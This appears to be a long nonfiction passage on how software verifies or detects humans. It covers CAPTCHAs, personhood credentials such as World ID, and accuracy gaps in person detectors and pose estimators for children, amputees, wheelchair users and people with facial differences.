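The supervisor could also type her orders at home and send them over a network. The robot would then have no voice or body to examine, only a few lines of text that software could also have sent. The robot can't run her over at that distance, so it only has to decide whether to obey. Websites have had this problem since the 1990s. Most have asked visitors to solve a puzzle, and some now accept a digital credential from an issuer that has verified the holder is human. Software now solves many of the puzzles at least as well as people do. A credential is much harder to fake, but it shows only that a person enrolled at some point, and the order may still come from software.

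### A bet on what software can't do

In 1996 the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, a kind of Turing test to check that a person was behind each request to a web service. Before the service handled a request, the user would have to solve a problem that people find easy but the best programs known often get wrong.

An online poll soon showed why a service might want proof that its users are human. In November 1999 the website Slashdot asked which graduate school was the best in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon used programs to vote for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

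The poll is the first example in *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), which formally defined these puzzles. Under the definition, at least a share α of people must be able to pass the test with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must amount to a solution of an artificial intelligence problem that researchers agree is hard. A designer might want 95% of people (α) to pass at least nine times in ten (β), and no existing program to pass more than one time in ten (η).

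The designer must also publish how the test works, and may keep secret only the random choices behind each puzzle. A test that took its questions from a secret book wouldn't qualify, because anyone who got the book could pass without advancing artificial intelligence.

As long as people do better than programs, a tester can widen the gap by setting more puzzles. A program that solves one puzzle in ten will solve two in a row only one time in a hundred. People make mistakes too, so the tester can set several puzzles and accept anyone who solves more than a chosen number of them. If people solve a single puzzle at rate β and programs at rate η, the number of puzzles needed grows at most in proportion to 1 ÷ (β − η)², so halving the difference between the rates may mean setting four times as many.

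Von Ahn and colleagues couldn't prove that no program would ever pass, since they regarded the human brain as a program that does. Instead they described a "win-win situation" in which either software keeps failing the puzzles, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody writes software that solves them, and artificial intelligence has advanced. They noted that researchers had eventually solved most of the problems that anyone had stated precisely. Once software can solve a puzzle, the website that uses it needs a new one.

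### How the bet has gone

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the types found on popular websites. They then looked up how well software had done on the same types in earlier research.

| Puzzle | People's time | People's accuracy | Software's time | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
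| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Sliding a piece into place (Geetest) | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the software may have faced different versions of the puzzles. The figures for distorted text also understate how well people did. They measure how often at least two of the three people who saw the same image typed the same answer, and a difference in capital letters counted as a disagreement. Ignoring capitalization raises the average agreement from 65% to 85%. Even so, software was well ahead on text, and on hCAPTCHA it was faster and more accurate.

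Once software solves the puzzles better than people do, a correct answer becomes weak evidence that the solver is a machine. Suppose people and programs attempt hCAPTCHA equally often, and take the better of the two human scores. The chance that a successful solver is human, h ÷ (h + m), is then 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.98), or about 45%. Setting more puzzles makes this worse, because a person would solve three in a row about 53% of the time and the program about 94%. A program can also make mistakes on purpose to get past a website that turns away anyone who does suspiciously well.

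Designers have responded with puzzles that take several steps. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents, programs that operate a web browser by themselves, on 20 modern types of puzzle. It left out distorted text and simple image sorting because ordinary recognition software can already solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to run and solved 5%. These agents date from May 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's puzzles stop today's software.

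A newer test, *HLL* (2026), also assesses how an agent reaches its answer. The agent sees a verification page, clicks or drags something, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of time or moves. In the hardest setting, a correct answer counts only if the record of the agent's actions also passes a set of checks.

Websites were already judging behaviour as well as answers. Google's reCAPTCHA can let a visitor through after one click on a box, or show her images to sort if it still hasn't classified her as human. In the study by Searles and colleagues, 85% of people on the easy setting and 71% on the strict one only had to click. Earlier researchers had written software that passed the click test every time. Checks on movement could also count against a person whose hands shake or who controls the cursor with her eyes.

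Attackers can pay people to solve a puzzle even if no software can. Searles and colleagues describe businesses that employ people to do this in sweatshop-like conditions, and the price of a solution is a fraction of a cent. If a robot required a solved puzzle before each order, a hired stranger could solve it and a program could then send the order, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the order came from a human.

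### The people whom puzzles turn away

The 2003 definition did not require that everyone be able to pass. If α is 95%, a test can qualify even if one person in twenty fails it every time. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that colour-blind people might do badly on a test that depended on telling colours apart.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has written about this problem since 2005 and published a revised draft of *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* in 2021. According to W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*, most tests of this kind block people who are blind or deaf, have poor sight or hearing, or have a cognitive disability such as dyslexia. An earlier draft, W3C's *CAPTCHA update* (2018), reported that the puzzle often "determines that the user is not human" when the user is disabled, which is a miss.

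The usual alternative for blind people is a recording of distorted speech, which doesn't help someone who is also deaf and may not help other people either. In 2014 Janina Sajka, one of the editors of the 2021 draft, circulated a list that includes people who can't understand a distorted computer voice, who run out of time, or who don't realise they can click a button. Some people never get used to the puzzles because there are so many versions.

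These problems are hard to fix because many disabled people use software to read the web. A screen reader turns the text on a page into speech or braille. If a website adds a written description of the image for screen readers, a bot can read the description too.

Surveys of ordinary users can miss all of this. Participants had to solve ten puzzles to complete the main study by Searles and colleagues, so it left out anyone who couldn't. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. In a follow-up that recorded who gave up, 174 of the 574 people who started didn't finish. A website would have lost all of them, although some probably quit just because they were bored or badly paid.

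A robot's owner has another reason to avoid puzzles. An operator who sees on a screen that the robot is about to hit somebody shouldn't have to pick out pictures of traffic lights before she can stop it.

### Checking the person once

An issuer could instead check that someone is human once, in advance, and give her a way to prove it whenever a machine asks. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed this as a defence against AI systems that pose as people online. The proposal relies on two things that they say AI can't do: pass convincingly as a person offline, and break modern cryptography. (A robot like Asimov's Byerley would defeat the first.)

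They leave the choice of cryptography open. One common design works as follows:

1. A woman applies to an issuer, such as a government office. It checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. She might appear in person, or show a passport that she once had to appear in person to get.
2. Her phone creates a long random number, s, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a list of approved ones.
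3. When a service called v asks for proof, her phone computes a pseudonym, p = H(s, v). H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out s from p.
4. The phone sends p together with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that p comes from a secret on the approved list but reveals nothing else, including which secret it is.
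5. The service checks the proof and looks up whether it has seen p before.

If she returns to the same service, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so she can't pose as a second person. At another service, the pseudonym is different and nobody can connect the two pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the issuer and the services pool their records. She could still reveal the connection in other ways, such as by using the same email address at both services.

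Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but Adler and colleagues want there to be several issuers. A person could then hold a few credentials, which is too few to run large numbers of fake accounts. A single issuer would enforce a stricter limit, but it could shut somebody out of every service that required a credential.

This doesn't help the warehouse robot much, because a burglar could enrol like anyone else. The supervisor's signing key is better evidence of who sent an order than a credential designed to hide who she is. Her employer presumably also knows she is human from having hired her.

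Personhood credentials are more useful for a robot that takes requests from strangers. Suppose a city lets anybody use an app to ask a cleaning robot to deal with a spill. A prankster with a thousand accounts could keep the robot busy all day. With credentials, the city could allow each person three requests a day without finding out who they are. The same method would have limited the Slashdot voters to one vote per credential, and a student's program could have cast that one vote without doing any harm.

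### World ID and the regulators

The largest system of this kind is World ID, formerly Worldcoin. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, developed it. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a metal ball that photographs the face and irises. The system turns the iris image into a code, which it uses to check that the person hasn't enrolled before.

World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By its third anniversary in July 2026, it claimed more than 39 million users, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*, and its customers included Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign. But by the company's own count, Orbs had verified only about 18 million people as human, fewer than half of those users. The company also reported that more than 475 million proofs had been issued.

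World has been in trouble with regulators since 2023. In 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning after complaints that it gave people too little information, collected data from minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. World had already scanned the irises of about 400,000 people in Spain, and El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) puts the reward at about €80 each in the project's own cryptocurrency. The Bavarian regulator, which leads the case because the company's main European base is in Germany, ruled in December 2024 that World had broken EU data protection law and told it to delete the iris codes it had stored without adequate security. World reopened in Barcelona in February 2026 but suspended scanning within days, after the Spanish agency warned that it had to show why it needed biometric data at all.

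Kenya's regulator also objected to the payments, because people are supposed to give such data voluntarily. Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that the regulator has since confirmed that World deleted the data it collected from Kenyans. In October 2025 Colombia's regulator ordered the company to permanently stop processing such data there and to delete the iris codes. The regulator rejected World's appeal in June 2026, and the company can't appeal again, according to El Colombiano's *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity*.

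World told the Colombian regulator that it encrypts the iris data, splits it into fragments and spreads them across several computers. The regulator accepted these as legitimate security measures. But it held that they don't make the data anonymous if the system can still single out a person, as Semana's *Sanción de SuperIndustria a poderosa compañía que recolectaba información escaneando el iris* reports.

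This objection would apply to any issuer that uses biometrics to limit each person to one credential. To notice that someone has come back for a second, the issuer has to recognise them, even if it never learns their name. An issuer that scans irises, for example, has to keep something derived from each scan, however thoroughly scrambled. So even a credential that proves only that its holder is human depends on recognising individuals at enrolment. An issuer that checks passports also has to keep a record of who has applied, but a leaked passport number is less serious because people can replace their passports but not their irises.

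### Who is using the credential now?

The Orb establishes that a person was present on the day of the scan. She might later lend her phone to a friend, sell access to it or have it stolen, and her own software could use the credential while she sleeps. In each case, the service would receive the same valid proof.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit. People would prove that they are human and then hand the account over to an AI system, much like being paid to solve puzzles.

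Their main reply is that a credential only has to limit the scale of deception. A fraudster might hand her one verified dating profile to an AI agent, but it will find fewer victims than a thousand profiles would. If the service catches her, it can suspend her credential, and she can't come back under another name. This argument is convincing for polls, dating sites and the cleaning robot, where one fake person does little damage. It is much weaker when a robot controls something dangerous, because a single deception can be enough, as when a burglar gets a robot to open a loading door.

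To deal with theft and lending, they propose that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove themselves again, for example by showing that they still have the passport. A thief would then have less time to use a stolen credential. But frequent checks are a nuisance, particularly for people who aren't comfortable with technology. Issuers also have to decide how easily to replace lost credentials, since lax rules may let someone collect several and strict ones may lock out a person who has only lost a phone.

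Adler and colleagues see some advantage in letting a holder's own software use the credential. An AI agent could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person, and the owner would risk suspension if the agent caused harm. They argue that agents without such proof would look suspicious, so honest owners would have a reason to provide it voluntarily. Honest people without a credential could also look suspicious, and Adler and colleagues concede that others might discount what they write. The credential doesn't reveal the owner's name, so someone harmed by the agent couldn't rely on it to sue the owner.

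World is trying to narrow the gap between enrolment and use. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World now offers banks a combination of credentials, checks on AI agents and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. A thief with the supervisor's phone would find it harder to give dangerous orders if each one required a liveness check. But Adler and colleagues warn that software can increasingly imitate a live face on a video call, even one that moves on request.

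A real face wouldn't prove that she had written the order either. That may not matter for authority, because an order drafted by her software is still hers if she reads and approves it. The robot needs evidence that she approved this particular order, so her phone should display its exact words before she agrees, and her key should sign them. If she proved only that she was human and awake, her software could still send a different order.

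### Who can't enrol?

Credentials spare people from solving puzzles, but they exclude people in other ways. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on passports or identity cards would leave them out at first. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics.

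World doesn't require an identity document, but it registers only adults. Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), though users still have to visit an Orb to get its proof of being human. Someone who can't travel to an Orb can't get that proof, even with the app.

Having several issuers would help, because someone rejected by one could try another. Services could also ask for credentials only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. For example, the city could let anyone report a spill by telephone and ask for a credential only in the app. But an issuer that scans faces or eyes may still reject some people because its software can't process how they look.

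## Whom do camera systems fail to recognise as human?

Software that can't process someone's appearance is more dangerous in a robot than in an office that issues credentials, because the robot may be moving towards that person. Camera systems detect most adults who stand or walk in plain view. They miss children more often, and one system missed marines who somersaulted towards it or hid under a cardboard box. Software that locates people's joints often marks a limb where one is missing, or a natural joint on an artificial limb, though it usually places the remaining joints well. People with unusual faces have trouble mainly with software that checks who they are, which is a separate task from detecting that a person is there.

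### From labelled pictures to a confidence score

A person detector is software that marks the people in an image and gives each mark a confidence score. Engineers typically build one like this:

1. Labellers draw a box around each person in many thousands of pictures.
2. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, proposes boxes for each picture and gives each box a score from 0 to 1.
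3. A training program compares these boxes with the labellers' boxes and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. It goes through the whole collection many times.
4. In use, the detector deletes near-duplicate boxes and drops every box that scores below a threshold the engineers have chosen.

The network learns whatever patterns distinguish the boxes from the background in its training pictures, and nobody gives it a definition of a person. One of these patterns is probably a head above a pair of shoulders. The patterns are proxies for being a person, and the engineers may not know exactly which ones the network relies on.

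The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.97 to a worker standing in the aisle, 0.45 to the jacket on the coat stand, and 0.35 to a woman crouching behind a tote. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot finds the worker but misses the woman. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds both people but also mistakes the jacket for a person. No threshold lets it find the woman and ignore the jacket, so the engineers would need a better detector or another sensor.

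### Seventeen points on a body

A pose estimator is software that locates a fixed list of body points in an image. One widely used list has 17 points: the nose, and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. It comes from COCO, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs. For each point, a typical estimator scores every part of the image and places the point where the score is highest. Some part always scores highest, so the estimator places a left ankle even for a man who doesn't have one, unless the score is low enough for the software to drop the point.

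The labels encourage this. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* that the usual labels can mark a point as visible, hidden or uncertain, but not as nonexistent. An estimator trained on them learns to guess where hidden joints are. This is useful when a pallet hides a worker's legs, but it also leads the estimator to predict a leg that an amputee doesn't have.

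Many pose estimators first run a person detector, then search for the 17 points inside each box it draws. They can get a leg wrong without losing the person, because the detector has already found the person from the head, trunk and other visible parts. Other estimators find all the joints in the picture and then group them into people, so they have fewer joints to work with when someone is an amputee.

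### People with missing or artificial limbs

*InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on video. It uses 313 videos from YouTube and the archives of the International Paralympic Committee, showing 398 people who had lost limbs or been born with limb differences. About half wore a prosthesis. Labellers marked the 17 COCO points wherever they existed, and eight more for the possible ends of residual limbs (what remains of an arm or leg).

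The pictures show three typical mistakes by an estimator trained on COCO. It marked a natural ankle on a prosthesis. It missed the end of a residual arm and marked the left wrist on the person's trunk. Where one thigh was much shorter than the other, it marked the knee halfway between hip and ankle.

The same study found that estimators were good at locating the joints people still had. It used average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model's points are close to the labellers' points and its most accurate answers have the highest confidence scores. ViTPose-H, a large estimator trained only on COCO, scored 81.5 on the ordinary joints of people with limb loss and 78.8 on COCO's own pictures. Du and colleagues had chosen clips that centred on the person and removed those with severe blur or heavy obstruction, while COCO has many crowded and awkward photographs, so the higher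 score doesn't show that amputees are easier to process. Average precision also ignores invented joints, because it only compares points that the labellers marked.

To catch invented body parts, they added a measure of consistency. If a woman's arm ends below the elbow, an estimator should assign higher confidence to the end of her arm than to the missing wrist. Even after training on these videos, the models got such comparisons right only 54% to 74% of the time. Two estimators designed for video scored between 0 and 17 on the ends of residual limbs, compared with about 70 to 82 on shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles.

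The order of the steps seems to matter too. DEKR, which finds joints without first boxing each person, scored 68.6 on COCO but 55.8 on people with limb loss. YOLOX-Pose, which finds people and their joints in a single step, scored 71.2 on COCO and 80.0 on people with limb loss. Missing people would have lowered its score, so it can't have missed many in these clear videos. But the same model scored only 53.4 on the more varied photographs in the study by Qi and colleagues.

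These results suggest that a detector will usually notice an amputee in plain view. But the tests measured how well software placed joints, and none of the results show how often a person detector missed an amputee altogether. A robot's manufacturer would have to measure that separately.

Much of the trouble comes from limits on what labellers can record. *LDPose* (Ying et al., 2025) extended pose estimation to people with limb deficiencies in ordinary photographs, and *ProGait* (2025) provides videos of people trying newly fitted artificial legs. The table shows how each set of labels would record a woman with a running blade below her knee.

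| Labels | Collection | What they record below her knee |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | about 250,000 labelled people | an ankle, which the labeller has to place on the blade |
| Ying et al. | 28,000 images | the end of her residual leg, and nothing for the blade |
| *ProGait* | 412 clips of four above-knee amputees | parts of the device, labelled as ordinary joints |
| Qi and colleagues | 36,400 images | an absent ankle and an artificial toe |

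The last scheme is the most accurate, because a blade touches the ground but has no ankle. It could also help a robot plan its path, since a robot that steered around an invented shin and foot might clip the blade, which curves away from where a natural leg would be.

An invented joint can also help someone by accident. If a robot accepted only bodies with all 17 points as human, an estimator that wrongly gave an amputee a full set of joints would let the robot recognise her. A more accurate estimator would make the robot miss her. The fault would be in the rule, but an engineer who improved the estimator without checking the rule could make the robot more dangerous.

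### Blades, handstands and unusual builds

Camera systems can fail to recognise athletes as human because of their equipment, positions or size, and evidence about one of these causes doesn't apply to the others.

In *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) filmed six people with running blades as they walked, jogged, jumped, squatted, climbed stairs and got up from the floor. The participants ranged from teenagers to a man in his sixties. The researchers used reflective markers to measure the true positions of the participants' joints and compared these with estimates from ordinary video.

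The best existing model, SAM 3D Body, misplaced the joints that people had by 78 mm on average, roughly the width of a palm. It also drew a natural lower leg where the blade was. The model from *AJAHR* (2025), built specifically to recognise amputations, did worse, with an average error of 125 mm. It sometimes classified a natural limb as missing when something hid the limb from the camera.

SAM 3D Body's error was between 60 and 83 mm for the four people with one blade, and was 83 and 102 mm for the two people with two blades. This fits the idea that error increases with the amount of artificial limb. But Wen and colleagues had only six participants and filmed no runners with natural legs for comparison. An error of 78 mm also matters much more when a coach is studying someone's stride than when a robot is keeping a metre away.

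Even when all of a gymnast's or diver's joints are present, a detector trained on people standing and walking may give them a low score, because a handstand puts the head below the hips and a tuck hides the chest behind the knees. Participants in the blade study jumped and balanced on one leg, but none turned upside down. The main results from Du and colleagues cover sports competitions but don't separate them by sport. Neither study therefore gives an error rate for a gymnast in mid-air.

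Unusual height could also make a robot misjudge distance. A single camera can't tell a small person nearby from a large person far away, so some software assumes a typical height. Suppose it assumes 1.7 m and sees somebody 10 m away. If she is a basketball player 2.2 m tall, it will place her at

10 × 1.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 7.7 m

and the robot will slow down too early. If she is 1.2 m tall, it will place her at about 14.2 m, and the robot may slow down too late. The detector has found her in both cases, so a low miss rate wouldn't reveal the problem. A laser scanner or a second camera would avoid it by measuring the distance directly.

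### The marines and the cardboard box

The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the best-known failure involving unusual movement in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, had developed a person-detection system as part of Squad X, a programme meant to make a squad more aware of its surroundings. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), engineers spent six days training the system, then challenged marines to walk up and touch the robot undetected.

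Eight marines tried to avoid detection by an AI camera system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, though WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Two others approached under a cardboard box, giggling. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that marines also used trees as a disguise.

The somersaults illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use. The marines in the training pictures were presumably walking most of the time. A somersaulting man has the same head, arms and legs as a walking one, but the patterns the system had learned to associate with a person may appear only briefly in each somersault, or not at all.

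The box exposed a different weakness, because it hid almost everything that makes a person recognisable as human. A human guard would also have seen only a box, but would have realised from its movement across the field and the giggling that someone was inside. The system was designed to detect people and did not flag a moving box as suspicious.

The story is an official's recollection of a single trial. It includes no detection rate for marines who walked normally, and eight people trying to evade a camera aren't typical of people at work. Detectors have also improved since. But a warehouse worker who isn't trying to hide can produce much the same image as a marine under a box if she carries a large carton in front of her, and the carton may also block her view of the robot.

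### Children and skin colour

The evidence is strongest for children, because researchers have compared many detectors on the same pictures. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), 82% of the detectors, including the 24 best performers, missed children more often than adults. The average gap was 0.04, which presumably means four percentage points. Most detectors also missed women more often than men, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

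*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four datasets and found a much larger gap. On average, the miss rate for children was about 20 percentage points higher than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so a single poor detector can't explain it.

The 2019 study suggests several causes. Children are a minority of the population (18% of people in France were under 15), and they are in school when researchers tend to take street pictures. They are also smaller, and more likely to be running, playing or bending down to pick something up. Better data would help with the first two causes, but children's smaller size would remain.

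Detectors can miss smaller people because they fill fewer pixels. If a car's camera first detects a 1.7 m adult from 34 m away, a 1 m child would appear as tall in the image only at 20 m. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 28 m to stop. It would stop in time for the adult but hit the child, even if its detector worked equally well for adults and children who appear the same size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares groups of pedestrians at similar image heights to see whether a difference remains. This helps to explain gaps in detection, but a gap caused by size still puts children in danger.

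A warehouse robot moving at walking pace needs only about 2.1 m to stop, and at that distance a child fills much of the image. Its miss rate should therefore be lower than in street tests, which include distant pedestrians. But a low camera may capture only part of someone standing so close.

Findings about skin colour are mixed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier research in which detectors missed pedestrians with darker skin more often, but *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for darker and lighter skin. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different detectors and pictures. An average over many pictures could also hide a gap that appears only in poor light, so a robot that works at night should be tested at night on people with a range of skin tones.

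### A woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing software for driverless vehicles in a simulation. When she tested how it responded to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, the simulated vehicle ran the friend over. The developers expected the software to improve after training on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus repeated the test after that training, the simulated vehicle ran her friend over again, with greater confidence.

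Treviranus presumed that the software had learned how wheelchairs usually move and expected this one to go the other way. If so, it may have recognised the woman as a person in a wheelchair but predicted that she would move out of the vehicle's path when she was moving into it. A test of the person detector alone could have missed this error.

The story describes a few simulations, so it gives no miss rate for wheelchair users, but it shows that adding typical examples can make things worse for someone who isn't typical. Researchers have begun to generate artificial pictures of wheelchair users, and Qi and colleagues list one collection of about 2,500 images. These should help systems recognise people whose chairs hide part of their bodies, but a still picture doesn't show which way a chair is about to move.

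### When software rejects a face

In 2025 WIRED reported that an American driver's licence office had repeatedly rejected photographs of a woman with a genetic condition that affects her facial muscles. Others have had similar trouble. For *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024), the charity Face Equality International analysed 60 survey responses from people with conditions such as burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and reconstruction after cancer.

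| Technology | Never worked | Worked occasionally | Worked sometimes | Always worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Banking and other secure apps | 14% | 4% | 29% | 21% |

One person couldn't open a bank account because an app "would not approve that I was human". Another lost time on a job application because two identity apps didn't accept their face as real. Passport photo booths told some people to open an eye that was already as open as it would go.

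These percentages cover only respondents who had used the technology, and the survey had no comparison group. E-gates often fail for people without facial differences too, and the people most annoyed by them may have been the most likely to answer. Face Equality International acknowledges that the sample is small and unrepresentative, and that respondents couldn't always tell why the technology had failed. The survey is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how much more often it affects people with facial differences.

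It would also be wrong to conclude that a warehouse robot would miss these people. Several kinds of software were involved:

- Face detection looks for a face in the picture.
- A quality check tests whether the picture meets rules, such as having both eyes open.
- Face verification compares the picture with a stored one to decide whether both show the same person.
- A liveness check looks for signs of life, such as a blink.

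An e-gate that rejects a traveller after comparing her face with her passport photograph has failed to confirm her identity, but it hasn't classified her as an object. A person detector can also use the whole body, so it may find somebody whose face is covered or turned away. The app that wouldn't approve its user as human is closer to failing to detect a person, though the respondent's description doesn't show which check failed.

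Respondents whose conditions affected how their faces moved seemed to have more trouble with several technologies, though the numbers were too small to be sure. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to blink or smile on command for a liveness check. If a robot accepted orders only after such a check, it might refuse her every time.

### Posters, mannequins and humanoid robots

Camera systems also detect people who aren't there. In 2018 a system for catching jaywalkers in the Chinese city of Ningbo displayed the face of a well-known businesswoman, Dong Mingzhu, on a public screen used to show offenders. It had photographed her portrait in an advertisement on a passing bus.

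Standard tests can miss the error of mistaking a picture of a person for a person. The labellers of CityPersons, a collection of street pictures for testing pedestrian detectors, marked people on posters and reflections in windows as areas to ignore, so a detector isn't penalised for putting a box around a poster. This is reasonable for testing how well software recognises the appearance of a person, but a robot's owner wants to know whether a person is present. Software that measures depth can reject a poster because it is flat.

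Mannequins are harder to tell from people because they have depth as well as the right outline. Car makers also have a reason not to reject them. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests automatic braking by driving cars at dummies of adults and children. A car whose detector classified every dummy as an object might fail the test. As with the tag hung from a mine roof, the testers want this false alarm, but the test gives designers little reason to train a detector to tell dummies from people.

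A humanoid robot is harder still to tell from a person, because it moves by itself and its makers may have copied human proportions. If nobody has labelled humanoids in the training pictures as something else, the detector hasn't been trained to score them much lower than people. The studies of children and skin colour measured how often detectors missed people, so they don't show how often detectors mistake humanoids for people.

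Engineers could train the detector on pictures of humanoid robots with their own label. But it might then learn to treat metal joints and exposed carbon fibre as signs of a robot, and start missing people with artificial legs or exoskeletons. Mistaking fewer robots for people wouldn't justify missing these people, and the engineers would notice the problem only if they tested the detector on people with prostheses before and after the change.

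### How a good average hides a dangerous one

Imagine that a detector meets 100,000 people. It misses 0.5% of the first 99,000, which is 495 people. The other 1,000 belong to a group that it misses 20% of the time, which is another 200. In total it misses 695 people, so the average miss rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.695%

Someone in the small group is 40 times as likely to be missed as anyone else, and the group accounts for about 29% of all misses despite being 1% of the people. A buyer who saw only the overall miss rate of 0.7% would probably be pleased and would not see this difference.

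The average miss rate can fall without any improvement for the smaller group. If engineers halve the majority's miss rate to 0.25%, the average falls to about 0.45%, but the system still misses one in five people in the smaller group, which now accounts for about 45% of all misses.

A test on randomly chosen people will hardly reveal the problem either. Of 1,000 people, about ten would belong to the small group. The detector would miss about two of them and about five of the others, and nobody would find a pattern in those seven failures unless they had recorded who was in each group.

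### Do the remedies work?

Broader training data helps camera systems handle artificial limbs, but it is hard to get. Only 0.19% of the labelled elbows in Ying et al.'s photographs were prosthetic. Qi and colleagues searched the web and social media and found only 1,807 usable new pictures. They set aside 437 for testing and used an image-editing model to make versions of the rest with new scenes and poses. They discarded about 62% of the results, mostly for faults such as impossible prostheses, and kept 9,558. This raised the share of prosthetic elbows to 5.81%.

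They then trained estimators on the enlarged collection and tested them only on real photographs. ViTPose-L's average precision rose from 80.5 to 90.0. They also developed a training rule that penalises impossible combinations, such as a wrist on an arm that ends above the elbow, and gives rare labels more weight. They reported how much each step helped the smaller ViTPose-B.

| Training | Recognised artificial joints | Recognised absent joints | Average precision |
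|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 55.1% | 56.6% | 82.0 |
| Real and generated pictures | 63.3% | 58.5% | 81.9 |
| Both, with the new training rule | 75.5% | 75.8% | 82.0 |

The generated pictures and the new rule made the model much better at telling natural, artificial and absent joints apart, but they didn't help it place joints more accurately. Training on real pictures alone had already raised its average precision from 78.1 to 82. ViTPose-L also recognised 90.2% of artificial joints in frames from *ProGait*. This is encouraging because the frames came from a different source, but they show only four people.

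The remedy may make small models less accurate. When Du and colleagues trained pose estimators on COCO and their own videos together, the score of the largest, ViTPose-H, held steady on COCO's ordinary pictures. The score of the smallest version of YOLOX-Pose fell from 52.6 to 41.7, partly because it had to locate eight more points. A robot with a cheap processor may have to use a small model, so its maker can't assume that the largest model's results will apply.

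Building a model specifically for an overlooked group doesn't always solve the problem either. SAM 3D Body, trained on a large and varied collection, placed blade users' joints more accurately than the model designed for amputees, which was trained largely on simulated limb loss because real examples were scarce.

Reporting error rates by group would have exposed the small group in the example, but only with a large enough sample. If a detector misses a share p of some group, the chance that it finds all n members in a test is

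(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that misses 0.5% of wheelchair users has about a 5% chance of detecting all 600 in a test. So a manufacturer who wanted 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 0.5% would have to test about 600 wheelchair users without a single miss. With only six people, a detector that missed one person in five would still detect all of them 26% of the time. Extra video of the same six people wouldn't solve this, because a detector that misses someone once is likely to miss them again.

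A manufacturer could recruit 600 wheelchair users, but finding 600 people who push their chairs backwards might be impossible. For groups that small, it can test individual cases and fix what fails, without claiming to know the failure rate. It would also have to test the whole robot, because the danger to Treviranus's friend came from the vehicle's prediction of where she would go.

Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures paired with text, may be better at recognising people who look or move unusually, because their training data covers a much wider range of scenes. The text may also mention that people do somersaults and wear running blades. The warehouse memory system Industrial ReMEmbR already uses such a model.

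Before generating their pictures, Qi and colleagues ran a test of image editors that offers some indirect evidence. They used six general-purpose models to change the poses of people with limb loss and checked 100 results from each. GPT Image 2 preserved the artificial or residual limb in all 100, but clearly changed the pose in only 36. Google's two models preserved the limb in 96 and 88, Qwen-Image-Edit in 28 and FireRed-Image-Edit in 20. The spread shows that general training doesn't guarantee good results with unusual bodies, although editing a prosthesis correctly isn't the same as recognising its wearer as human. A buyer would need miss rates for the particular model in the robot, measured on the people the robot is likely to encounter.

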